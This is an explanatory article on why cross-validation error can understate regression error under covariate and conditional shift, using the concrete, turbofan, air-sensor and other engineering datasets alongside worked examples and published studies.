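# Cross-validation and test-set design under covariate shift: why validation error can understate regression error on new domains

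## What does cross-validation estimate, and what is covariate shift?

Cross-validation is a standard way to estimate how large a predictive model's errors will be on data not used to fit it. An analyst sets aside some rows of a dataset, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predictions for the set-aside rows with their known outcomes. The analyst repeats this until every row has been set aside. For a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price or a temperature rather than a category, the result is a typical size of error.

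Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs, or covariates, have a different distribution in use than in training, while the outcome still depends on them in the same way. Even when done correctly, cross-validation can then give a misleading estimate of the model's error in use, because every row it tests comes from the training distribution.

Concrete is a convenient example because it hardens slowly and builders want to know its eventual strength early. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) contains 1,030 strength tests. Each row gives the amounts of seven ingredients, the age of the concrete (1 to 365 days) and its strength in megapascals (MPa). Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, split this dataset at 28 days. The 749 tests at ages up to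 28 days represent the source, the distribution the training data come from. The 281 tests on older concrete represent the target, the distribution on which the engineer will use the model. Each group is a domain (also called an "environment"), which is a group of data with a common origin, such as a site, a period, a machine or, here, a range of ages.

### k-fold cross-validation, step by step

Suppose an engineer has only the 749 younger tests. Ten-fold cross-validation goes like this:

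1. Shuffle the rows and deal them into ten groups, called folds, of 74 or 75 rows.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other nine, about 674 rows.
3. Predict the strength of every row in the first fold and record the squared difference between prediction and measurement.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, fitting the model from scratch every time.
5. Average the 749 squared errors.

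The engineer then usually fits one last model to all 749 rows, and that is the model that goes into use. In symbols, write $k(i)$ for the fold that holds row $i$, and $\hat f_{-k(i)}$ for the model fitted without that fold. The error on row $i$ is $e_i = y_i-\hat f_{-k(i)}(x_i)$, and with $n$ rows the score is

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}.$$

This is a mean squared error, in squared megapascals. Its square root, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), is easier to read because it is in the outcome's own units. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If nine predictions are off by 2 MPa and the tenth is off by 20 MPa, the mean absolute error is 3.8 MPa but the RMSE is 6.6 MPa. To compare datasets with different units, Lawal and colleagues divide the RMSE by the outcome's range over the whole dataset.

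The other common measure, $R^2$, compares the model with a constant prediction. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, define it as

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MST}},$$

where MSE is the model's mean squared error on new data and MST is the mean squared error of a rule that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average outcome of the training data. A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1. A model no better than the average has an $R^2$ of 0, and on new data the figure can fall below zero without limit.

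$R^2$ is hard to compare across domains because it depends on how much the outcomes vary as well as on the errors. An RMSE of 5 MPa gives an $R^2$ of 0.89 where strengths have a standard deviation of 15 MPa, and 0.49 where the standard deviation is 7 MPa. $R^2$ also depends on which average is used as the baseline. Hawinkel and colleagues derive their estimator by assuming that old and new outcomes have the same mean, which is unlikely to hold for concrete past 28 days. Older concrete is mostly stronger, so the young concrete's average predicts its strength poorly, and using that average as the baseline inflates $R^2$. The older concrete's own average is a stricter baseline.

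### Two jobs: estimating error and choosing a model

Cross-validation is used both to estimate how accurate a model is and to choose between models, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A company deciding whether to buy a forecasting tool, an example from Wager's *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019), needs to know how accurate the tool is, whereas an analyst deciding between two models needs to know only which is better. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009), psychologists were holding out data to check predictions in the 1930s, but the idea of choosing models by cross-validation dates from the 1970s.

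Wager shows that a cross-validation score can be a poor estimate of a model's error but still a good way to choose between models. Wager fitted two methods that combine many decision trees, a regression forest and gradient boosting, to 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,600 rows each. The forest was noticeably more accurate on fresh data. Across simulations, the two methods' cross-validation scores had almost the same distribution, so a single score gave little indication of which method had produced it. But within each simulation, the forest consistently had the lower (better) score.

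This is because most of the random variation in the score comes from noise in the outcomes, which no model can predict. Both methods are scored on the same rows, so the noise cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. The remaining difference mainly reflects how far each method's predictions lie from the true regression function, the average outcome at given inputs. Wager's proof covers models that converge to the true function at rates within a certain range, and it assumes that all rows come from a single distribution. Under covariate shift, the noise would still cancel, but the remaining difference would be an average over source inputs, and the methods may rank differently on the target.

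Using the same cross-validation score to choose a model and to estimate its error adds a small bias, even when the data distribution does not change. If an analyst tries fifty models and reports the lowest score, that score is low partly by chance. The remedy, which Arlot and Celisse trace to Stone in 1974, is to treat model selection as part of fitting and repeat the full selection within each set of training folds.

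### What the score is an estimate of

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation score is a better estimate of the training procedure's average error than of the error of the final model, the one the engineer will use. The average is over all the models that the procedure would produce from other training sets of the same size, drawn from the same population.

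Their argument assumes a linear model with constant Gaussian noise, fitted by least squares, with the inputs held fixed. Under these assumptions, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. Since the final model's true error depends only on its coefficients and the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the score carries no information about whether this particular training set produced a model with unusually low or high error. An engineer would learn as much about the model's error from the score of a second laboratory that had tested the same mixtures at the same ages and obtained its own measurements. With many rows and few inputs, this hardly matters because different training sets produce nearly the same model.

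A second qualification is that the cross-validation score tends to overstate the final model's error slightly, as Arlot and Celisse show. Each model in the ten-fold procedure trains on about 674 rows and the final one on 749, and more data usually means smaller errors. (One sentence in Bates and colleagues has the bias running the other way, which looks like a slip, since the smaller training sets they give as the cause would raise the error.) Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, call such a bias pessimistic. An optimistic bias understates the error, as happens when an analyst scores a model on its own training rows. Because the procedure's built-in bias is pessimistic, it cannot explain why a model does worse on a new domain than its score suggested.

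The usual standard error for a cross-validation score is also too small. It does not account for the correlation between errors in different folds, which arises because every row is used for both training and testing. In a simulated classification problem with 90 rows and 1,000 inputs, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. They propose a wider, corrected interval, but it still describes error on the source population and cannot replace an estimate of error on the target population.

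Cross-validation roughly estimates the average error of models fitted to samples of about this size and tested on rows from the same distribution. For that estimate to apply to future use, the held-out rows must be independent of the training rows and representative of the rows the model will be used on later. These assumptions are easy to forget because cross-validation works for almost any algorithm and almost any kind of data, which Arlot and Celisse give as the reason for its popularity.

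A simulation in Xu and Tibshirani (2022), *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, tests cross-validation's assumption that future rows resemble the training rows. They generated outcomes from a linear rule with 50 inputs, fitted the lasso (a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero) to 100 rows, and tested it on 1,000 more. They varied only the spread of the test inputs and kept the rule the same. Cross-validation predicted the test error well when the training and test inputs had the same spread, and much less well when the spreads differed.

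### Covariate shift, conditional shift, overlap and extrapolation

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, a paper with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind, where the people or conditions observed differ in their make-up from the population of interest. Write $p_S$ for the source distribution and $p_T$ for the target. Covariate shift means

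$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, point out that ordinary cross-validation is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the error in use, because it averages the error over the training inputs, $p_S(x)$, rather than the inputs met in use, $p_T(x)$.

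How serious this is depends on overlap, the condition that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source with positive probability. Lawal and colleagues made a version of the concrete problem in which overlap holds. They randomly assigned tests to the source, with a probability that fell as the concrete's age rose, and put the rest in the target. Both groups cover the full range of ages, but the target contains far more old concrete. Since the assignment depended only on age, which is an input, the shift is a pure covariate shift. When overlap holds, an analyst can compute the density ratio $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, which is how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, and use it to weight the held-out rows.

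Under the cut at 28 days, overlap fails completely because every target row is older than every source row. Every prediction is therefore an extrapolation, meaning a prediction for inputs outside the region the training data cover. Reweighting the data on young concrete cannot produce a test on old concrete. It is also hard to say what "the same relation" means, because the 749 younger tests cannot confirm or refute a claim about strength at day 90. Extrapolation can be less obvious than this, as when a new mixture has an ordinary amount of each ingredient but in a combination nobody has tested.

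Conditional shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Suppose the builder switches to a supplier whose cement hardens more slowly, and the dataset has no column for supplier. The same recipe at the same age now gives a different strength. If the dataset recorded the supplier, an analyst could describe the switch as a change in the inputs. So whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional depends partly on which inputs the model has. If the engineer dropped age from the concrete model, moving to older samples would change the strength of a given recipe, and an extrapolation in age would become a conditional shift.

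### Three causes of an over-optimistic score

Validation error can be too low because the training and validation rows are not independent of each other, because the inputs change, or because the relation between inputs and target changes. These problems break different assumptions, so a fix for one may not help with another. They often occur together, and people tend to describe all of them as a failure to generalise.

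*Dependence* between rows can make validation error too low even without covariate shift. If a laboratory pours one batch of concrete and crushes samples of it at 3, 7 and 28 days, a random split will often put two of the samples in training and one in validation. The model can then use what it learned about that batch to predict the validation sample. Lawal and colleagues measured this effect on NASA's simulated turbofan data, in which each engine contributes many rows and the task is to predict how many cycles it has left. They built 95 percent prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, and set their width from the errors on held-out rows. When they held out whole engines, the simplest variant's intervals contained the true value for 96 percent of rows from unseen engines. When they held out random rows, so that every engine had rows on both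 sides of the split, the figure fell to 90 percent, even though the unseen engines had the same kind of fault as the training engines. Rows from a familiar engine are easier to predict, so the errors on held-out rows were too small. Keeping each engine, batch or patient on one side of the split removes this problem.

A change in the inputs can make a validation score misleading even when all the rows are independent. OpenML, another public repository, lists only 14 distinct ages among the 1,030 concrete tests, or about 74 tests per age on average. Random folds will therefore nearly always contain ages that also occur in the training rows. Ten-fold cross-validation on young concrete rarely tests predictions at ages missing from the training rows, the only kind the target requires. Keeping each batch on one side of the split would not help, because the held-out batches would be just as young.

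*A change in the relation* is the hardest of the three to notice beforehand. Lawal and colleagues also used hourly readings from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, with a certified instrument beside it measuring the true carbon monoxide level. They fitted models to the hours before December 2004 and tested them on the hours after. On any single input, at most 1.6 percent of the later hours fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and an ageing sensor had changed the carbon monoxide level that went with a given reading. The intervals from one method, a Gaussian process, contained the true level in at least 93 percent of held-out hours from before December, but in only 69 to 74 percent of hours from December to March. Weighting the earlier hours to resemble the winter inputs cannot correct for this, because the weighted hours still have the old relation between readings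 and carbon monoxide. Only outcomes measured in the winter, or in an earlier period when the relation had changed in a similar way, could have revealed the error.

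## Why can RMSE rise on a new domain when the relation between inputs and output is unchanged?

RMSE can rise even when the relation between inputs and output stays the same, unlike in the winter sensor readings, where the relation had changed. RMSE averages squared errors over the inputs before taking the square root, and a model's errors are usually larger at some inputs than at others, so a different mix of inputs gives a different RMSE.

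Write the outcome as $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true regression function and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. For a model $\hat f$ that is already fitted, the expected squared error on a distribution $D$ is

$$\mathbb E_D\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\sigma^2(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2\big].$$

The first term is the noise variance and the second is the squared gap between the fitted and true functions. There is no cross term because the noise averages to zero at every input. Under covariate shift, $f$, $\hat f$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same functions on the source and the target, and only the input distribution they are averaged over differs. The shift would not change the error if the sum of the noise variance and the squared gap were the same at every input. In practice the sum varies, and the target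 error is higher when the target has more of the inputs where it is large.

The size of the error can vary across inputs because the model family cannot represent the true relation $f$, there were too few training data to find the right model in that family, or outcomes are noisier at some inputs than at others.

### A model family that does not contain the true function

Suppose $y=x^2$ and an analyst fits a straight line. The source inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. With unlimited source data, least squares gives the line $x-\tfrac16$. On the source, this line is never more than $\tfrac16$ from the curve, and its RMSE is 0.075. Past $x=1$ the gap widens, and at $x=2$ the line predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4. The RMSE on the target is 1.157, about 15 times the source RMSE. If the outcomes also have noise with standard deviation 0.1, the RMSE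 is 0.125 on the source and 1.161 on the target.

Cross-validation on a large noisy source sample would give an error of about 0.125, which is correct for the source. An analyst who did not know the noise level could easily mistake all of this error for noise. Collecting more source rows would not improve the line, since it is already the best one for the source.

A line can fit the target as well as it fits the source. The best line on the target is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$, and its noise-free RMSE there is also 0.075. The best fit of a misspecified model depends on the input distribution, which is why Shimodaira's original paper on covariate shift proposed weighting the training data.

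A shift in the inputs can change RMSE even when the target inputs stay within the source range. If they were uniform on $[0.9,1]$, the noise-free RMSE of the source line would be 0.123, compared with 0.075 on the source. If they clustered near 0.21 or 0.79, where the line crosses the curve, the RMSE would be close to zero.

Here, adding an $x^2$ term easily fixes the problem, and cross-validation on the source would favour it. In practice, nobody knows the form of $f$, and a richer family has more coefficients to estimate.

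### A correct model with too little data

Now suppose that the true function is a straight line and the analyst fits a straight line. Each training sample gives a slightly different fit. The fitted lines nearly agree in the middle of the data and fan out on either side. With $n$ training inputs of mean $\bar x$ and variance $s^2$, and constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the fitted value at $x$ is

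$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]=\sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{n s^2}\right).$$

The $1/n$ term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from the mean of the data. For 20 points with mean 0.5 and variance $\tfrac1{12}$ (the values for a uniform distribution on $[0,1]$), the variance of the fitted value is $0.05\sigma^2$ at $x=0.5$ and $3.80\sigma^2$ at $x=3$. Adding the new outcome's noise variance, $\sigma^2$, gives an RMSE of $1.02\sigma$ at $x=0.5$ and $2.19\sigma$ at $x=3$.

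Unlike misspecification, this problem shrinks as the source sample grows. With 2,000 points spread the same way, the variance at $x=3$ is only $0.038\sigma^2$. This low variance makes the fitted line accurate at $x=3$ only if a line is the right model there, which source data cannot confirm.

With several inputs, the distance that matters is relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, analyse Gaussian inputs with a linear true function. They take the principal directions of the training inputs, with variances $\lambda_i$, and measure how much the target inputs vary along each of them, $r_i$. Their model resembles a neural network with one layer of random weights, but ordinary least squares shows the idea more simply. If all inputs have mean zero and there are many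 rows, the average variance of its predictions on the target is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{r_1}{\lambda_1}+\frac{r_2}{\lambda_2}+\dots+\frac{r_p}{\lambda_p}\right).$$

Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the sum is $p$, the number of inputs. Take two uncorrelated inputs with training variances of 1 and 0.01, so the sum is 2. If the two variances are swapped in the target, the sum becomes 100.01 and the variance of the predictions is about 50 times as large. If all of the target's variation is in the first input instead, the sum is 1.01 and the variance of the predictions falls by about half, so a covariate shift can also help. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, showing that when the overall scale of the inputs stays fixed, many shifts can be ranked by whether the error must rise or fall.

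The formula also accounts for the untried concrete mixture with ordinary amounts of every ingredient. If water and cement always rose together in the training data, the direction "more cement, less water" has a tiny $\lambda_i$, so even a small shift in that direction puts a mixture far from the data by this measure.

### Noise that varies with the inputs

Even a perfect model has error from noise in the output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for most source inputs and 0.3 for most target inputs, the RMSE of the true function can roughly triple, and no model can do better. If the figures are reversed, validation on source data overstates the error on the target.

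*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated classification problem. Some of its predictors are computed from the target distribution, so a mismatch between source and target cannot cause their errors. Their accuracy still changed as the simulated shift grew, because the target problem became intrinsically harder or easier.

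A higher RMSE on a new domain therefore doesn't show that the model is at fault. One check is relative regret, which Liu, Wang and colleagues use in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. It is the source-trained model's target error divided by the lowest target error that any model in the same family could reach, minus 1. In the noisy $x^2$ example, the relative regret in mean squared error is about 86. It is zero when the model is right and only the noise has increased. Calculating it requires enough labelled target data to train a good model, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

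### How trees, networks and Gaussian processes extrapolate

Flexible models can approximate almost any function where they have plenty of data, so misspecification affects them less inside the source range. Outside that range, their predictions depend mostly on how the algorithm extrapolates.

A *tree ensemble*, such as a random forest or gradient boosting, divides the inputs at thresholds and predicts a constant within each region. Every threshold lies between training values. An input beyond the last threshold therefore falls in the outermost region and gets the same prediction however far out it lies.

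A *ReLU network* is a neural network whose units output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones through unchanged, which makes the network piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, no more units switch on or off, and the prediction continues in a straight line whose slope was not fitted to any data in that region.

A *Gaussian process* predicts by combining training outcomes, giving more weight to those with nearby inputs. With the usual kernels (the functions that set how the weight falls with distance), predictions farther from the training data depend less on that data and approach a default value, usually the training average, while their estimated uncertainty grows.

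Lawal and colleagues compared all three on simulated buildings. They trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25 percent and predicted the heating load at 40 percent, where the average load was 25.4 kWh/m². The table shows their results alongside an idealised version of the $x^2$ example, in which each model has learned the curve perfectly on $[0,1]$. Beyond $x=1$, the trees stay at 1, the network continues with the slope it had there, and the Gaussian process drops immediately to the training average of $\tfrac13$.

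| Model | Beyond the training range | Noise-free RMSE on $[1,2]$ for $y=x^2$ | Predicted heating load (observed 25.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Stays at its edge value | 1.59 | 22.8 |
| ReLU network | Continues in a straight line | 0.45 | 24.5 |
| Gaussian process | Returns to the training average | 2.18 | 21.9 |

The Gaussian process figure for $x^2$ overstates the error, since a real Gaussian process returns to its prior mean gradually and may follow the trend for a while first. All three idealised models would have zero noise-free error on the source, but their target errors differ by a factor of nearly five. The misspecified line's target RMSE of 1.157 would be lower than that of two of them.

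The network did best in both examples because the outcome kept rising, but it does not always do best. Across the seven severe shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, two of which were conditional, the five-network ensemble had an average RMSE of 0.36 of the outcome's range, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for several tree-based methods. A likely reason is that the error of a straight line with the wrong slope grows steadily with distance, while a constant is wrong only by as much as the outcome has moved.

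### Splitting a gap into covariate and conditional parts

So far we have assumed that the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged. An analyst who finds a real gap between validation error and target error does not know whether that assumption holds, and will want to know how much of the gap covariate shift can explain.

Let $R_S(x)$ be the model's expected squared error at input $x$ when outcomes follow the source relation, and $R_T(x)$ the same under the target relation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the standard two-part split, writing $\mathbb E_S$ and $\mathbb E_T$ for averages over source and target inputs:

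$$\mathbb E_T[R_T]-\mathbb E_S[R_S]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_T[R_S]-\mathbb E_S[R_S]}_{\text{covariate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_T[R_T-R_S]}_{\text{conditional}}.$$

The covariate part holds the error at each input fixed and changes only the distribution of inputs. The conditional part measures how the error at the same inputs differs between the source and target relations. Estimating $\mathbb E_T[R_S]$, the source error at target inputs, requires overlap between the source and target inputs.

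Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the relations only where both domains have data. They define a shared distribution $C$ with density

$$p_C(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},$$

which is high only for inputs that are common in both domains. The gap then has three parts:

$$\mathbb E_T[R_T]-\mathbb E_S[R_S]=\big(\mathbb E_C[R_S]-\mathbb E_S[R_S]\big)+\mathbb E_C[R_T-R_S]+\big(\mathbb E_T[R_T]-\mathbb E_C[R_T]\big).$$

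The middle part is the conditional shift, and the first and last parts both count as covariate shift. The first is large when the source inputs that also occur in the target were already the harder ones for the model. The last is large when the model does badly on target inputs that were rare or absent in training.

To estimate the three parts, the analyst:

1. trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, using equal numbers of each, and records the probability $g(x)$ that an input came from the target;
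2. weights each source row by $g(x)$ and each target row by $1-g(x)$, so that rows typical of only one domain count for little;
3. computes the weighted average error in each domain, which gives $\mathbb E_C[R_S]$ and $\mathbb E_C[R_T]$, and subtracts.

The method uses target outcomes, so it can diagnose a gap only after someone has measured it.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. They measured classification accuracy, but the method also works for squared error. In one test they trained a model on data from West Virginia without education as an input, and its accuracy fell from 70 percent there to 61 percent in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to conditional shift and 2.1 to the two covariate parts. When they added education to the inputs and retrained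 on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent. Leaving out education had created a conditional shift, as the unrecorded cement supplier did.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all ages. Most people in the training group are still in school, which makes them easy to predict. The method attributed 17.2 points to inputs rarely or never seen in training and almost nothing to conditional shift. They then trained on data that included all ages but over-represented the young. Weighting those data to match the general population raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

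The conditional part depends on how good the weights are. If the classifier is poor, the weighted source and target rows will still differ in their inputs, and some covariate shift will be counted in the middle term, as conditional shift. The covariate parts do not distinguish between misspecification, estimation variance and noise. Averages can also hide large losses of accuracy in subgroups. Singh and colleagues test for subgroups with such losses from either kind of shift, and point out that the people affected by covariate shift may not be the ones affected by conditional shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) examines the conditional part in more detail, looking for the few inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed.

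Cai and colleagues say their decomposition is invalid when source and target do not overlap at all. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the problem comes from the usual definition of conditional shift. The source data do not determine how the output depends on inputs the source never produces, so the size of any change there is arbitrary. Chen and Xia propose a definition that pairs source inputs with target inputs, preferring close pairs, and averages the difference between the paired outcome distributions.

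This quantity is always defined and can be estimated, but it does not isolate changes in the relation between inputs and output. In the $x^2$ example, every target outcome is at least as large as every source outcome before noise, so the average difference is $\tfrac73-\tfrac13=2$ however the inputs are paired. The measure therefore indicates a large conditional shift even though $y=x^2$ holds everywhere. For concrete older than any in the training data, it would likewise mix the ordinary effect of age with any real change in the relation.

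### How common is conditional shift?

Liu and colleagues applied the method of Cai and colleagues to tabular data from the US census, taxi trips and road accidents, mostly moving models from one state or city to another. They examined 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87 percent of these pairs, more than half of the drop was conditional, meaning it was attributed to a change in the relation between inputs and output (their introduction gives the figure as 80 percent). Moving an income model from California to Puerto Rico lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and 89 percent of that drop was conditional. For taxi data from New York and Bogotá, the whole 16.1-point drop was conditional. The conditional share was much smaller in a shift over time, where a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017 and only 13 percent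 of the loss was conditional.

They attribute this to tables leaving out much of what determines the outcome, such as local economic conditions and policy. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect less conditional shift in image data.

These figures do not show that most shifts are conditional, because the pairs were chosen for their large drops and changing state or country changes many unrecorded factors at once. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five commonly used datasets and tested them on the smallest, the relative regret was small, which suggests that the relation was much the same in both groups. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), a version of the same study, covered eight datasets and 172 pairs and again found conditional shift to be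 the most common kind.

The closest evidence for regression comes from *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Towers at 207 sites measure the carbon dioxide and water vapour that ecosystems exchange with the air. The task is to predict these hourly flows at other sites or in later years from 13 inputs, including temperature, humidity and satellite measurements of vegetation. The inputs omit or only partly record important influences such as soil. *FLUXtrapolation* compares three ways of choosing the test data: later years at the same sites, 40 randomly chosen unseen sites, and the 40 hottest sites.

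They measured covariate shift by how accurately a classifier could tell training inputs from test inputs. To measure conditional shift, they weighted the test rows to resemble the training inputs, dropped those without a similar training row, and checked how far the RMSE still exceeded the RMSE on held-out training rows. Covariate shift was smallest for later years and largest for the hottest sites. Conditional shift followed a different order. For water loss from plants and soil, conditional shift was pronounced for later years and the hottest sites, and smaller for random new sites. The relation between inputs and output could therefore change even when the test inputs were similar to the training inputs.

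Some of that excess may come from how the data were split. Fries and colleagues pooled the hours from all training sites before splitting them, so the held-out hours probably came from the same sites and seasons as the hours used for fitting. As with the turbofan engines, that would make the held-out error too low and the apparent conditional shift too large.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) asked whether covariate shift, which can be observed, could indicate the size of the unobserved shift in the relation between inputs and output (conditional shift). They used 680 replications of social-science experiments, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, and tried to predict the effect at one site from the data at another. Weighting participants by age, gender, education and similar characteristics was not enough, and intervals that assumed pure covariate shift missed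 the new site's result too often. But when they measured both shifts on a common standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller, so the covariate shift could serve as a rough upper bound on it.

This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' findings, because a shift that is small on that scale can still cause most of a model's extra error. The setting was also favourable, because the laboratories were trying to repeat the same experiment. Jin and colleagues warn against expecting the pattern when, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Jin and colleagues were also predicting average effects, which may behave differently from predictions for individual rows.

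Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, doubt that treating the two kinds of shift separately is useful. If a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in that variable changes both at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downward because of how the hidden variable differs between domains. The decomposition would still attribute part of the error to each kind of shift, though both have the same cause.

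Without outcomes from the new domain, an analyst can only assume that the relation between inputs and output is unchanged. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) does not make this assumption for datasets split by region, patient age or clinical cohort, on the grounds that nobody can verify it between, for example, American and European heart patients.

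## How large is the gap in real regression problems?

Lawal and colleagues found that the typical RMSE of regression models was 1.4 to 70 times as large under new conditions as under familiar ones, depending on the dataset. Their study, the source of the concrete, turbofan and air-sensor examples, measures the gap most directly because it tests the same fitted models under both conditions. Larger tests exist for molecules and AI benchmark scores, but they select test rows by outcome, which makes them harder to interpret as covariate shift.

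### Seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift

In each dataset, Lawal and colleagues picked one variable along which an engineer might go beyond the training data, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship. They then built three tests:

- *In distribution.* They kept only the rows below a cut-off and split them at random, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. Cross-validation on the source aims to estimate the error on such a test set.
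- *Soft shift.* As in the overlapping version of the concrete data, they assigned each row to the source with a probability that fell as the variable rose, and put the rest in the target. A row with an average value had a 50 percent chance of joining the source. One standard deviation above the average, the chance was 18 percent, and one below, it was 82 percent.
- *Hard shift.* Rows below the cut-off form the source and rows above it form the target.

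Two of the datasets do not quite fit this scheme. The turbofan data are split by type of fault. The hard shift goes from engines with a failing compressor to engines that may also have a failing fan, and the soft shift adds a random 20 percent of the second group to the source. The air sensor data are split by calendar time, which is not one of the model's inputs. In both cases the relation between inputs and outcome can change, so these two hard shifts are conditional shifts, while the other five are extrapolations.

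Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods, including Gaussian processes, neural networks and tree ensembles. They mainly studied prediction intervals, but every method also gives a point prediction, so its RMSE can be measured. They trained on at most 3,000 rows, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tuned the models without target data. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the median RMSE was under hard shift than in distribution. The median covers eleven methods and excludes one that can decline to give an interval.

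| Dataset | Outcome | Source → target | Growth in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% | 1.4 |
| Turbofan | Cycles left before failure | Compressor fault → compressor and fan faults | 1.4 |
| Air sensor | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 → from December 2004 | 2 |
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days → older | 3.6 |
| Buildings | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% → 40% | 5.6 |
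| Naval turbine | Compressor decay | Up to 21 knots → 24–27 knots | 14 |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 → higher | 70 |

Averaged over the seven datasets, each method's RMSE was between 0.044 and 0.061 of the outcome's range in-distribution, and between 0.18 and 0.39 under hard shift. Methods with similar in-distribution error differed widely under hard shift. One neural network had the same in-distribution error as two of the tree-based methods (0.050) but about twice their error under hard shift.

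The two conditional shifts produced small gaps, 1.4-fold and 2-fold. This is weak evidence that conditional shift is mild in general, because the target's sensor readings in both datasets mostly stayed within the source's range, whereas the source and target did not overlap in any of the five extrapolations.

The factors in the table also depend on where Lawal and colleagues put the cut-off, and they tried only one per dataset. Moving the concrete cut-off from 28 days to 90, for example, would change both the training data and the distance to the target. Three of the datasets come from simulators, and the yacht data come from towing-tank tests. Only the air-sensor data come from a real deployment over time.

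### An optimistic score without any shift

When Lawal and colleagues held out random rows instead of whole engines, their turbofan prediction intervals were too narrow. The widths indicate how much too small the held-out errors were.

The simplest of their methods gives an interval that extends the same distance above and below every prediction. That distance is roughly the 95th percentile of the absolute errors on the held-out rows. The interval's average width was 0.66 of the outcome's range when whole engines were held out and 0.50 when random rows were. Since the outcome runs from 0 to 125 cycles, the 95th percentile of the errors was about 41 cycles by engine and 31 by row, so holding out random rows understated it by about a quarter.

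The intervals were least reliable in one band of remaining life, where they contained 90 percent of the true values when whole engines were used to set their width and 78 percent when random rows were used.

An analyst who had validated on random rows and then encountered the new fault would have seen both effects at once. The 95th percentile of the error is about 1.3 times as large when the data are split by engine as when they are split by row, and the new fault raised the RMSE 1.4-fold. These factors cannot simply be multiplied because they use different measures of error, but the effect of splitting by row is clearly not small compared with that of the shift. Lawal and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by keeping each engine's data on one side of every split.

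### Do gains from tuning carry over?

Lawal and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen on source validation data still helped after a shift. For each method, they usually tried eight settings, always including the default. They fitted each candidate to part of the source training rows, scored it on the rest, and refitted the best one on all the source training rows. They then compared the tuned model with the default on each test set.

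The comparison evaluated prediction intervals with the Winkler score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. For a 95 percent interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. A method therefore cannot score well with very wide intervals or with narrow ones that are often wrong.

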